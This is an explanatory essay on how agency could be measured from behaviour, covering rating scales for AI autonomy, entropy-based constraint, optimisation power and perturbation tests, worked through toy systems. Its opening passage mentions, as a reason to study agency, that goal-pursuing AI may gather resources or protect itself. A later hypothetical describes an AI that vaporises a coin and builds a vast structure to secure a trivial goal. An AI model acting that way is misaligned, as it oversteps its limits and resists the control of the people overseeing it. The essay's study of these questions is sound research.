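# Measuring agency from behaviour: predictable futures and rival tests

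## What a measure of agency from behaviour must do

Agency is a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. A person choosing a route to work has it and a pebble presumably does not, while opinions differ about thermostats, bacteria and chess programs. A measure of agency from behaviour is meant to settle such cases. It uses a record of what a system did, or experiments on it, to estimate how much of an agent the system is, without requiring us to decide first whether it has a mind. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's puzzle of what principle could decide whether a rock, a thermostat and a robot each have agency.

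AI has made measuring agency a practical problem. A system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in conditions its designers never anticipated, and it may gather resources or protect itself because those help with almost any goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for developing tools that detect agents. Some researchers would rather build AI that is not agentic, as *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out, but a developer who claims to have done so needs some way of showing it. Regulators also need a way to measure agency if a rule is to apply only above a certain level of it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats the agency of systems built on large language models as separate from their intelligence, and divides it into how rigid a system's preferences are, how long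 it can work without human direction, and how stubbornly it keeps to a goal when its first approach fails. Even a catalogue of agents needs a criterion for inclusion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) includes only systems that do most tasks independently, though they may still rely on a person for critical decisions.

### Rating scales and who does the rating

The word "agent" has no agreed meaning in AI. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, which is based on accomplishing tasks independently, with Anthropic's, which is based on a model directing its own processes and use of tools. Their compendium of existing criteria includes formulas that anyone can compute from a log, such as the percentage of tasks completed, but these mostly measure how well a system performs. For autonomy or purpose, the compendium mostly offers descriptions of ordered levels,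 and somebody has to judge which level fits a system.

One of its entries, the Functional Intentionality Test, shows how such a ladder works. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose that evaluators score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence, and then take the plain average:

$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P+F+V+T+C}{5}$$

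In Chiappetta and Mahari's test, an average score from 2.0 up to 3.0 puts a system at level 2, an average from 3.0 up to 3.6 puts it at level 3, and higher levels call for closer oversight. They give the example of an imagined assistant that drafts contracts and scores about 3.0. If one rater gives it 3 on everything, and a second rater agrees except for a 2 on volition, the second rater's average is 2.8 and the assistant drops to level 2. On volition, a 2 means that the system starts "simple subplans" on its own and a 3 means that it launches "multi-step plans", so a disagreement over whether a plan was simple can change how much oversight the system gets. Chiappetta and Mahari call their test a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and list the reliability of human scoring among the unresolved issues.

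Who does the rating matters too. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores six AI products from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once while someone is using them and once while they are idle. Presgraves built one of the six, a companion called Airi, and discloses the conflict of interest. Airi came first on both counts, averaging 3.71 in use, where the runner-up averaged 2.43, and 3.86 when idle, where the runner-up averaged 1.86. One part of the scale is closer to an experiment. To award a 4 for idle behaviour, the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and watches whether the system still does anything. This test still requires judgement, because many such systems run on an internal clock, and the rater must decide whether the clock only supplies computing time or counts as a schedule.

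A model can replace the human rater. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude rated 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running code or sending a message) for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, while small, well-scoped jobs such as booking a restaurant scored 3 to 4. No team of people could rate a million actions so cheaply, but Claude's scores are still opinions about how independent an action looks. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent against a taxonomy. This avoids the cost and risk of running the agent, but it also means that behaviour isn't measured. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends that where an element of agency leaves a trace in the record of behaviour, evaluators should estimate its score from that record instead of assigning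 it by inspection. The mathematical measures of agency go further, because each uses a formula or an experiment to get a result from behaviour without a rater.

### The basic vocabulary

Several of the terms come from the thermostat example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The thermostat's *state* is the current temperature of the room, say 65°F. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, here turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A policy may also be random, giving each action a probability. The *environment* is everything outside the system that its actions affect or that affects it, here the room, the heater and the weather. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over time: 65 and on, 67 and on, 69 and on, 71 and off.

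The other terms are easier to see with a mouse. MacDermott and colleagues place one in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese to the left or to the right. A *probability distribution* assigns each possibility a number, the numbers adding up to one; for the cheese it is ½ left and ½ right. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution leaves an observer. In bits, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

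The position of the cheese has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, an observer who can see the cheese has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the mouse's next move, and none if the mouse always moves toward it.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

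An observer who cannot see the cheese has 1 bit of uncertainty about which way the mouse will go. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, seeing the cheese cuts this to 0.72 bits, so the cheese's position and the move share 0.28 bits of information. For a mouse that never errs, they share 1 bit. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. If cheese counts +1 and no cheese −1, the 80% mouse earns 0.6 on average and a mouse that moves at random earns 0.

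Mutual information has no direction, and two things can share it without either affecting the other. The heaters in two neighbouring houses both come on when the weather turns cold, so each predicts the other. An *intervention* tests for influence by setting one variable by hand, overriding whatever normally determines it, and watching the others. Switching on the first heater in July does nothing to the second. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, use interventions to measure influence in bits. They toss a fair coin to decide whether to flip one binary cell in a simulated system, then look at another cell some steps later. If the simulation has no randomness of its own, the coin and the second cell share exactly 1 bit when the flip changes that cell and 0 bits when it does not. But if a second fair coin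 adds noise by also acting on the receiving cell, the shared information falls to zero, even though the flip still changes the outcome of each run.

### What makes a measure operational

A measure is operational if a stranger could run it without asking its inventor what to do. This requires stated inputs, a procedure that someone can compute, and a result that could come out either way.

A measure of agency depends on choices that are easy to overlook. LuValle and colleagues include the boundary between a system and its surroundings, the scale of observation and the time horizon in the experiment's specification, because calling something an agent does not determine them. Some appealing definitions also cannot be applied as they stand, because they use quantities that cannot be computed. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes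 a definition that requires the Kolmogorov complexity of an agent's history, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it, to keep growing in step with time. No procedure computes that length for every record, so anyone using the definition has to substitute an approximation, such as the size of a compressed file, and the result then depends partly on the approximation.

Many plausible ideas fail on the last requirement. Suppose we test for agency by checking whether a system's behaviour serves some goal. Abel and colleagues observe that a rock serves the goal of rolling down the hill, and that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20° serves the goal of setting it to 20°. The same problem arises mathematically, because a utility function that is zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Every system therefore passes the test, so the test can't distinguish one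 system from another.

A measure of agency should be tested on a control case, a system that is not an agent. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) presents a score, built from entropy and mutual information, that cannot exceed 0.5 and is near 0.3 for systems its authors count as agents. As a control, they use a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), which moves erratically but does not act on observations. It scored about 0.48. A score near 0.3 would have counted against the measure. However, this is only one control, and the authors concede that the experiments they compare differ in dimension, dynamics and computation.

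A measure can meet all these requirements and still track the wrong thing. LuValle and colleagues constructed controllers with identical information profiles, some of which succeed at their task while others fail. Similarly, a thermostat wired backwards heats the room when it is hot and stays off when it is cold, but over the same set of temperatures, its switching shares as much information with the thermometer as a working thermostat's does.

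### Six test systems

A handful of simple systems is enough to put pressure on any proposed measure.

A falling stone is a hard case for a measure of agency because it is so predictable. Given its position and speed, physics allows only one path, and the stone appears to optimise something by following it. Richard Feynman explained this in *A special lecture*. Every imaginable path between the same two end points has a quantity called the action (kinetic minus potential energy, added up over the journey), and the true path has a lower action than any other.

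A *random walker* moves left or right along a corridor on the toss of a coin. Ten steps give 1,024 equally likely paths, or 10 bits of entropy, and whatever path it has taken, it can still go either way next. Its possible futures are as varied as the corridor allows, but it doesn't choose among them.

A thermostat follows a fixed rule, but it keeps a room within a narrow temperature range whatever the weather, which looks like pursuing a goal. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools. An existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room. Designers who knew of the change would have built a different thermostat, so whether the system counts as an agent may depend on whether it includes the designers.

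Kenton and colleagues also give the example of a rock that happens to block a pipe. The rock is exactly the right size and stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, so someone who looks only at the result can't tell whether the pipe was blocked by accident or by design.

Most people would want the *cheese-seeking mouse* to score well on a measure of agency, but there is little behaviour to measure. A single choice between left and right gives at most one bit of evidence, and one lucky guess looks the same as skill.

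The last case is a *language-model agent with fixed weights*, a model whose internal numbers no longer change after training and which runs in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. It has too many possible trajectories to list. Its weights cannot adapt, but what it has read so far in a task changes what it does next, and it is not obvious which of these facts should count in a measure of agency. Its failures are also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent that consistently misses a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

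### Does an agent narrow the future or keep it open?

The people who propose measures of agency do not agree on what an agent's behaviour should look like, even roughly.

On one view, the more of an agent a system is, the smaller the share of its possible trajectories it is likely to follow. A hungry mouse left in a corridor with some cheese will be at the cheese a minute later, whereas a dry leaf in the same corridor could be anywhere. There may also be a sharp drop in probability, a "plausibility gap", between the few likely trajectories and the rest. Kenton and colleagues quote a related definition by Flint from 2020, in which an optimising system "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations".

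The rival view is that agents keep the future open. A system with many options, each with a dependable result, has high *empowerment*, which is the maximum information its actions can carry into what it later observes. Some researchers go further and drop goals altogether. The simulated agents in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) receive no reward. They act to maximise the entropy of their future actions and states, but they still seek food because it lets them keep moving.

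Kapelko describes a conflict between these views. If an agent is free, no short formula describes its behaviour, but an ideal optimiser always does the rational thing, which a short formula can describe. The perfect agent would therefore not be an agent. Kapelko responds that an observer could not predict the optimiser from its formula alone, and would also need to know all of its past experience. This preserves unpredictability, but it makes a system's predictability depend on how much the observer knows about it.

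Other researchers look at what explains the behaviour or what would change it, rather than whether the future is narrow or wide. Dennett's *intentional stance* means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he considers justified wherever it is useful. MacDermott and colleagues build a score on that idea, which they can estimate from recorded trajectories once they have a model of the situation and a candidate goal. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects and it had the chance to find out. Recording the mouse reaching the cheese a hundred times in the same square does not settle that, because the test requires someone to move the cheese.

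## Counting the futures a system is likely to take

The clearest statement of the view that an agent is a system with few likely futures is a comment that dxu, a user of the discussion site LessWrong, posted in the summer of 2024. dxu labelled it an exploratory "shower thought" that came out of a conversation with Claude. The comment contains no formula, but the idea is definite enough to calculate with, and a small example shows where it goes wrong.

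### From ignorance to a plausibility gap

For any physical system, whether a stone or a person, we can list every trajectory it might follow if we knew almost nothing about its state or surroundings. An *ignorance prior* is a probability distribution over these trajectories that expresses this lack of knowledge. In the simplest case, it gives every trajectory the same probability. It serves as the baseline distribution.

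Next, find a second distribution over the same trajectories, one that dxu describes as "simple, obvious, or otherwise notable", and use it to rank them. For a dropped stone, the law of gravity will do: paths that go straight down come at the top, and paths that loop or hover come at the bottom. Then draw a line across the ranking. The trajectories above the line form an *upper level set*, which contains every trajectory τ whose probability reaches some threshold θ:

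$$U_\theta=\{\tau : p(\tau)\ge\theta\}$$

A *plausibility gap* exists when the least likely trajectory in this set is still much more probable than the most likely one outside it. The trajectories in the set are then the plausible ways for the system to continue, and the rest are far-fetched. If the set contains only a tiny share of all trajectories, the system's present state and surroundings tightly constrain what it is likely to do.

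dxu claims that agents have a sharp gap and a tiny upper set. Inanimate things have barely any upper set, because their behaviour is "essentially entropic", and humans seem to fall somewhere in the middle. There is something to this. Knowing that a traveller wants to catch the 8:15 train rules out nearly every path she could take through the city.

Someone could make any trajectories look plausible by choosing a suitable second distribution. In another comment, about measuring simplicity by description length, dxu argued that physics limits such choices. On this view, no physical system could implement some encoding schemes, and nearly all the others would agree about which goals are natural. Even if that is right, it doesn't produce a usable number, because two schemes can broadly agree and still differ by a fixed hundred bits, which would be much larger than the differences between small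 systems.

### Ten steps left or right

The following example and its scoring method are illustrations and do not come from dxu's comment. A walker again takes ten steps left or right, and the baseline treats its 1,024 trajectories as equally likely. The walker's true probabilities determine the ranking. This choice is as favourable to the proposal as possible, since no one can object that the ranking was badly chosen.

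The trajectory constraint, in bits, is then the amount by which the walker's real behaviour is less uncertain than the baseline. With *p* for the walker's distribution and *q* for the baseline,

$$C=\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log_2\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = 10 - H(p).$$

The random walker has 10 bits of entropy and 0 bits of constraint because all its paths are equally likely. A walker that always steps right has 0 bits of entropy and 10 bits of constraint because one path is certain and the other 1,023 never happen.

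Constraint differs slightly from predictability. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a system predictable if some physically possible technology would let an outsider calculate well-calibrated probabilities for its future without destroying the system. The random walker is predictable in this sense, because anyone who knows about the coin knows the exact probability of every path.

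The interesting case is a walker that steps right with probability 0.9. Each step has 0.469 bits of entropy, so ten steps have 4.69 bits and the constraint is 5.31 bits. Its most likely paths look like this:

| Left steps | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Paths so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34.9% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 3.87% | 11 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.430% | 56 | 93.0% |
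| 3 | 120 | 0.0478% | 176 | 98.7% |

Drawing the line after two left steps closely matches dxu's description, since only 56 of the 1,024 paths, about 5%, lie above it, and they hold 93% of the probability. But there is no clear reason in the probabilities to draw it there. The largest drop, 31 percentage points, is between the path with no left steps and the paths with one. A line there leaves a single "plausible" trajectory, which the walker fails to follow about two times in three. Ratios don't help either, because each extra left step makes a path exactly nine times less likely. Depending on whether the line comes after zero, one, two or three left steps, the upper set is smaller than the whole by a factor worth 10, 6.5, 4.2 or 2.5 bits.

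On longer walks, the largest drop is an even worse guide. After 100 steps, the path with no left steps is still the most likely, and the largest drop still comes just below it, but the walker follows that path only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all its walks contain several left steps, even though each of those paths is less likely than the path with none.

Some systems have a clear plausibility gap. Suppose a system picks evenly among 16 of the 1,024 paths 99% of the time, and evenly among the rest the other 1%. Each favoured path is then over 6,000 times as likely as any other, so there is only one sensible place to draw the line between plausible and implausible paths. A tram that can turn either way at each of four junctions is such a system, because it has 16 routes and almost never leaves the rails. The gap occurs where there are hard barriers, and the biased walker has none.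 The figure of 5.31 bits can be calculated without drawing a line, which makes constraint without the gap the stronger version of the proposal.

### Marbles, stones and clocks

Suppose the biased walker is a mouse that steps towards cheese at the right-hand end of the corridor nine times in ten. A marble on a shaking slope that runs down to the right could behave the same way, moving downhill nine times in ten and getting knocked back otherwise. The mouse and the marble have the same probability of taking each of the 1,024 paths, so they have the same constraint, 5.31 bits, and the same gaps in the same places. No formula whose only input is the distribution of trajectories can distinguish them, because that distribution is the same for both.

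Simple deterministic things are more constrained than either. A dropped stone has one path to the ground, the hands of a working clock have one trajectory for the next hour, and the planets are predictable for far longer than any animal. These come at the top of a scale of constraint, above every human being, although dxu's claim puts inanimate things at the bottom.

dxu has a rule of thumb for other people's definitions of agency, which is to ask whether they would class a black hole as an agent. Black holes tend to pass definitions based on optimisation or compression, and dxu is unsure whether the fault lies in the definitions, in our intuitions, or in neither because black holes really are a special kind of agent. They pass this definition too. A black hole that nothing disturbs settles into a state that its mass, spin and electric charge describe completely, and few things have a more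 tightly constrained future.

We can call the stone directed without calling it an agent by asking where its direction comes from. According to *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), a goal-directed system is a small thing that moves within a larger field and takes its direction from that field, as a sunflower does from light. A rock falling in a well is minimally goal-directed in this sense, but it isn't an agent, because agency requires the right kind of hierarchy inside the system. That distinction seems sensible, but a list of trajectories doesn't show it. Gravity guides the stone and rails guide the tram, both from outside, while something in the mouse's brain guides the mouse, but the list shows only that all three have few likely paths.

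Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, have measured something close to constraint in both a physical system and trained AI agents. Their score is the information that a system's state S and action A share with its next state S′, as a fraction of the total entropy of all three:

$$P=\frac{I(S,A;S')}{H(S)+H(A)+H(S')}$$

As in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, the double pendulum, which has no actions and so no A, scored close to the maximum of 0.5. Trained controllers for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, averaged 0.33. If these scores are read as a ranking of predictability, the pendulum ranks above the agents, which is the reverse of dxu's order.

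The comparison is biased against the runner, though, because its actions add their own entropy to the score's denominator. Suppose that state, action and next state each have 4 bits of entropy, and that state and action together fix the next state completely. The score is 4/12, or 0.33. If there is no action and the state alone fixes the next state, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. Prediction is perfect in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that agents are harder to predict than pendulums. The pendulum's score alone is still a problem for dxu, because it shows that a system with no agency can come close to the maximum.

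That score also depends on how far ahead one looks. Hafez and colleagues sampled the pendulum a thousand times a second, and almost anything is predictable over a thousandth of a second. But a double pendulum can be chaotic, and *The Physics of Information* (2007) explains that an observer of a chaotic system has to keep taking new measurements to know its state as precisely as before. The pendulum's future may therefore be unpredictable over a minute. dxu's description of inanimate things as entropic fits this pendulum, smoke and weather, but not stones.

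### Agents that need to be unpredictable

The measure also wrongly gives low scores to good agents. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose each throw at random with equal probability. A player who does this over ten rounds makes all 59,049 possible sequences of throws equally likely, so she has 0 bits of constraint, the same as the random walker. A player who always throws rock has the maximum, 15.8 bits, but loses to any opponent who notices the pattern.

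In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) treat varied behaviour as a possible sign of greater agency. They point to simulated agents that seek food only because it lets them keep moving. These agents can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward, while behaving in far more varied ways. Kagan and colleagues suggest that they may have more agency, because their actions come from inside rather than from a rigid external goal. One can doubt that conclusion and still accept that a system can take many more routes than another and do equally well. In such cases, a measure of constraint gives the more flexible system a lower score.

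Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, defends the opposite thesis, that genuine autonomy implies unpredictability. The demand for an ever more complex history that Kapelko discusses comes from this work. Azadi defines an autonomous system as one that has internal states its inputs don't fully determine, generates actions from those states, and can read from and write to its surroundings. Azadi argues that if such a system can pursue arbitrary goals, it can imitate a universal computer by using its surroundings as memory. No algorithm can answer every question about what a universal computer will eventually do, so the same is true of the autonomous system.

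The proof is weak because it chooses a decision rule that makes the system imitate a universal computer, which shows that some autonomous systems can do this, not that all of them must. The conclusion also leaves room for many predictions, because undecidability concerns questions with no time limit. A laptop with unlimited memory would be a universal computer, yet anyone can say what it will print when asked to add two and two. Undecidability also doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Azadi notes that it arises in some cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a fixed rule, and few people would call those agents. Neither a narrow range of likely futures nor an unpredictable future seems to be what makes something an agent.

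### Letting the surroundings vary

A defender of dxu can fairly reply to the marble example that one corridor with the cheese always in the same place is too small a test. The original comment already asks for ignorance about the environment as well as the system's state, so the prior should range over many environments. An interactive web page, *Levels of Agency Demo*, shows why this matters, using three simulated agents that look for food. The first is programmed only to move right, but in the opening simulation nobody could tell it from the two smarter ones. Putting a wall between the food and the other two shows that one can plan a way round while the other just heads for the food.

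Suppose the cheese is at the left end of the corridor half the time and at the right end the other half, while the slope stays the same. The marble still rolls right, and its constraint stays at 5.31 bits. The mouse now heads left on half its runs, so its trajectories, pooled over both positions of the cheese, have 5.69 bits of entropy instead of 4.69. Its constraint falls to 4.31 bits, one bit below the marble's.

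This is because pooled constraint gives high scores to systems that respond little to their surroundings. A deep cellar stays at nearly the same temperature whatever the weather, so it would score higher than most animals.

A defender could instead calculate how much a trajectory reveals about where the cheese was. The answer is almost exactly 1 bit for the mouse and 0 for the marble, which separates the two. But the slope is part of the marble's environment. If it tilts left half the time and right half the time, the marble's path shares just as much information with the tilt as the mouse's path shares with the cheese's location. The defender then has to explain why the mouse pursues the cheese while the slope merely pushes the marble, which is the distinction the measure was supposed to supply. The defender could also count end results instead of paths and ask whether they survive disturbance,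 but that is a different proposal.

The reply also leaves open which environments to include and how to weight them. Including every physically possible environment would not work, because most are empty space or the insides of stars, where a mouse does no better than a marble. Someone has to choose environments in which a mouse can behave as it normally does, and it is hard to see how to do that without already having decided that the mouse is the agent.

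### The pull towards agency

dxu's comment also suggests that full agency may be an *attractor*, a state that a system moves towards from anywhere nearby, as a ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom. The attractor's *basin* is the set of starting points from which the system gets there. Systems close to full agency would become steadily more constrained and more agentic, while inanimate things lie outside the basin and would not move towards full agency. Humans, halfway between, would be on the basin's boundary. Such boundaries are often fractal, so that tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different outcomes. dxu finds this troubling for people trying to reach *reflective equilibrium*, the settled set of values that someone would arrive at by thinking everything through.

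A pull of this kind is plausible for some systems. A person who can plan may set up automatic savings or avoid bad company, and so make her later conduct more consistent. The rest of the claim is less convincing. If constraint measures agency, a falling stone starts at the top of the scale and should be deep inside the basin, yet dxu puts inanimate things outside it. A system halfway along the scale also need not be on the basin's boundary, since a ball halfway up the side of a bowl still rolls to the bottom. And if agency were a single number, the edge of the basin would be a particular value, not a fractal. Fractal boundaries need more dimensions, as with a pendulum that swings over three magnets and may come to rest at any of them. Testing the claim would require measuring the same systems repeatedly to see whether high scores rise while low ones stay the same.

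### How the six test systems score

The measure wrongly gives the maximum score to both the falling stone and the rock that happens to block a pipe. The rock scores this high because its only likely future is to stay where it is, and varying the water pressure doesn't change that as long as the rock holds. The random walker gets 0 bits, which is right, but the perfect rock-paper-scissors player also gets 0.

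The thermostat's score depends on what the observer records. If an unheated room could be at any temperature between 5° and 25°, and the thermostat keeps it between 19° and 21°, a single reading has 3.3 bits of constraint. The sequence of times at which the heater switches on and off depends on the weather and may have hardly any constraint. Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system has agency, because a thermostat appears to pursue a goal but only reacts.

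The cheese-seeking mouse scores no higher than a marble. In the original version of the example, where the mouse makes one move and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, it scores even lower. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese still goes left half the time, so it scores 0 bits, the same as a coin toss.

The constraint on a language-model agent's output is unusually easy to calculate, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or piece of a word). Anyone with access to those probabilities can compute it without running the model thousands of times. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a baseline that treats them all as equally likely has 16.6 bits of entropy per token. A model whose own entropy averages 1 bit per token therefore has 15.6 bits of constraint per token. Most of that constraint comes from writing English rather than gibberish,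 and a model that repeated one word forever would score higher.

The score also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks among likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so its constraint reaches the maximum. Hafez and colleagues, however, require that an agent's actions not be fully determined by its state, and they say a language model meets this condition because it samples at a temperature above zero. Lowering the temperature to zero, with every weight unchanged, would therefore make the model a perfect agent by dxu's measure but disqualify it as an agent under their definition.

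## Predictable results reached by unpredictable steps

*Belief in Intelligence* (2008), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a passenger in a strange city who can't guess a single turn the driver will make but is certain that the car will reach the airport. If the driver had started from the other side of the city, the passenger would have made the same forecast, even though every turn would have been different. Yudkowsky finds the same pattern in chess. He plays too weakly to predict Garry Kasparov's next move any differently from an ordinary grandmaster's, because in both cases he can only guess the best move he can find himself. But he can predict that the game will end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

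This suggests a repair to the measure of trajectory constraint, which is to look at where the paths end. A trajectory τ determines its outcome O, so its entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(\tau)=H(O)+H(\tau\mid O)$$

Suppose the driver has 64 equally likely routes, all ending at the airport. The path then has 6 bits of entropy and the outcome has none. A car rolling through the city with no driver might also have 64 equally likely routes, but each ending on a different street, so its outcome also has 6 bits. The two cars have the same trajectory constraint, but only the first has a predictable destination. Measuring outcomes also avoids giving a system a lower score for knowing more ways to reach its goal.

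### Optimisation power

A dropped stone's landing place is predictable too, so a predictable outcome isn't enough. Yudkowsky's measure also asks how highly the system ranks the outcome and how unlikely such a good outcome would be by chance. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, which he posted in October 2008, he turns this into a number. Someone ranks the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and chooses a baseline distribution *q*, which gives each outcome's probability when nothing is optimising. The optimisation power of reaching outcome *x* is then

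$$\text{OP}(x)=-\log_2 q(\{y : y\succeq x\}),$$

where the set contains every outcome at least as good as *x*. In Yudkowsky's simplest version, all outcomes count equally. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default distribution instead, meaning what we would expect if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because the baseline chance of doing at least that well is one in four. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

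Suppose the ten-step walker prefers to finish as far right as possible. A walk with no left steps scores 10 bits, and a walk with one left step scores 6.5, since 11 of the 1,024 paths finish at least that far right. A walker that steps right nine times in ten averages 7.0 bits. The random walker averages about 1.1 bits, because lucky walks raise the average and no walk can score below zero. About one random walk in a thousand scores the full 10 bits, so a single run proves little.

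The marble on the shaking slope also averages 7.0 bits, if we say that it prefers the right. Yudkowsky anticipates this problem, using the example of a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants heads adds nothing to saying that it always lands that way. He thinks it is worth describing a system as optimising when we can disturb it so much that we lose track of its steps, yet can still predict a narrow final outcome.

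Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* found cases where the score doesn't match ability. One imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. It could vaporise the coin and build a vast structure around the sun to check that the coin was gone, and it would still score only about 1 bit, because the coin already had an even chance of landing tails. Another imagined a village idiot who knows the password to an enormous bank account. He could bring about far less likely outcomes than Einstein without being cleverer. Yudkowsky himself separates optimisation power in one domain from intelligence, which he defines as efficient optimisation across many domains.

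The baseline causes more trouble. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a realistic baseline has to include facts about what is easy in each place. But how hard a result is to achieve is much of what we wanted to measure. Using utilities instead of a ranking, so that a near miss can count for almost as much as a hit, doesn't solve this. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring every utility from the worst possible outcome, and finds that the score then depends on a terrible outcome that never happens.

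### Moving the stone and the mouse

Alex Flint's essay *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) proposes an experiment instead of the comparison with chance. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set of starting points, called its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. The definition covers the whole system, including the surroundings, so nobody has to decide first which part is the agent.

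Suppose a stone is falling towards the fourth square in a row of eight, and a mouse is walking towards cheese on the same square. If undisturbed, both end there every time. Halfway through, an experimenter shifts each one sideways to a square chosen at random. The stone lands on whichever square is now below it, so its final position has 3 bits of entropy. The mouse walks back to the cheese, so its final position has zero entropy. No number of undisturbed runs would have revealed this difference.

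But the result depends on the choice of target. If the target is "on the ground" instead of "on the fourth square", the stone reaches it after every displacement, and there are far more positions in the air than on the ground. Flint's definition requires the target set to be smaller than the basin but doesn't specify how much smaller. Two experimenters could therefore run the same trials and reach opposite conclusions about the stone.

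### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl is a harder case, because it comes to rest at the bottom wherever we release it and however we push it. Flint accepts that a ball rolling in a valley is an optimising system, although one that isn't robust to changes in the valley's shape.

A different kind of disturbance distinguishes the ball from the mouse. If we put a ridge between the ball and the bottom of the bowl, the ball stops behind it, while a mouse can walk away from the cheese to get round a wall. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes the same point about water, which can't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. This suggests a scale on which a system is more of an optimiser if it recovers from more kinds of disturbance. It doesn't give a sharp boundary, since a fly at a closed window also fails to back away and leave by the door.

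The same discussion contains a more awkward objection, which is that a pinball, like the ride to the airport, reaches a certain result by unpredictable steps. Nobody can calculate its path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows that it will end up in the hole at the bottom. One reply is that predicting the pinball takes only local facts. If a coin toss decided every bounce, we could still work out that the ball reaches the hole, because every branch leads down. But the car could end up almost anywhere if coin tosses decided the driver's turns, so our forecast has to use the driver's destination.

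That is a good test of what an observer needs to know, but it works because the observer is ignorant. Someone who knew exactly how the driver chooses at every junction could predict the arrival step by step, without mentioning a goal. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says a sufficiently powerful mind might model human brains as moving parts in a machine. On his account, then, it is useful for us to treat the driver as an optimiser, but perhaps not for that mind.

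### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan, who works on AI safety, argues in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) that any definition that depends on the observer in this way breaks down once we have an algorithm's source code and can compute its behaviour directly. He also argues against the simpler idea that a system optimises a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, or with the system doing something random. A bottle cap would then count as an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle far better than no cap does. If one open bottle in twenty would still be full after a month of knocks, the cap scores 4.3 bits, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose.

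Filan concedes that Yudkowsky can exclude the cap, since calling it a rigid object of a certain shape is simpler than calling it an optimiser. So he adds a second example, his liver. Without a working liver he couldn't earn money, and it is hard to imagine what else the liver could do to raise his bank balance much further. Judged against a missing or random liver, it is therefore an excellent optimiser of his bank balance. The liver is too complicated to exclude with a simple mechanical description.

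One reply to the post noted that real optimisers produced both objects, since a designer made the cap and evolution made the liver, and suggested counting both as "downstream" of those optimisers. Filan answered that this would also put the earth's crust downstream of an optimiser for the number of Holiday Inns. Another reply compared the ordinary cap with a superintelligent one that has its own factory and is determined to stay on the bottle. Both normally keep the water in, but only the superintelligent cap does so when somebody tries hard to remove it.

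Perturbation explains both of Filan's examples fairly well. If someone takes the cap off the bottle, nothing about the bottle or the cap puts it back. If Filan lost a thousand pounds from his account, his liver would work exactly as before, whereas Filan might take on more work. The liver does respond to changes in the blood, which fits the ordinary view that it regulates some aspects of the body's chemistry. To find out what a system optimises, we should disturb the supposed goal and see whether the system responds, because removing the system shows only whether the goal depends on it.

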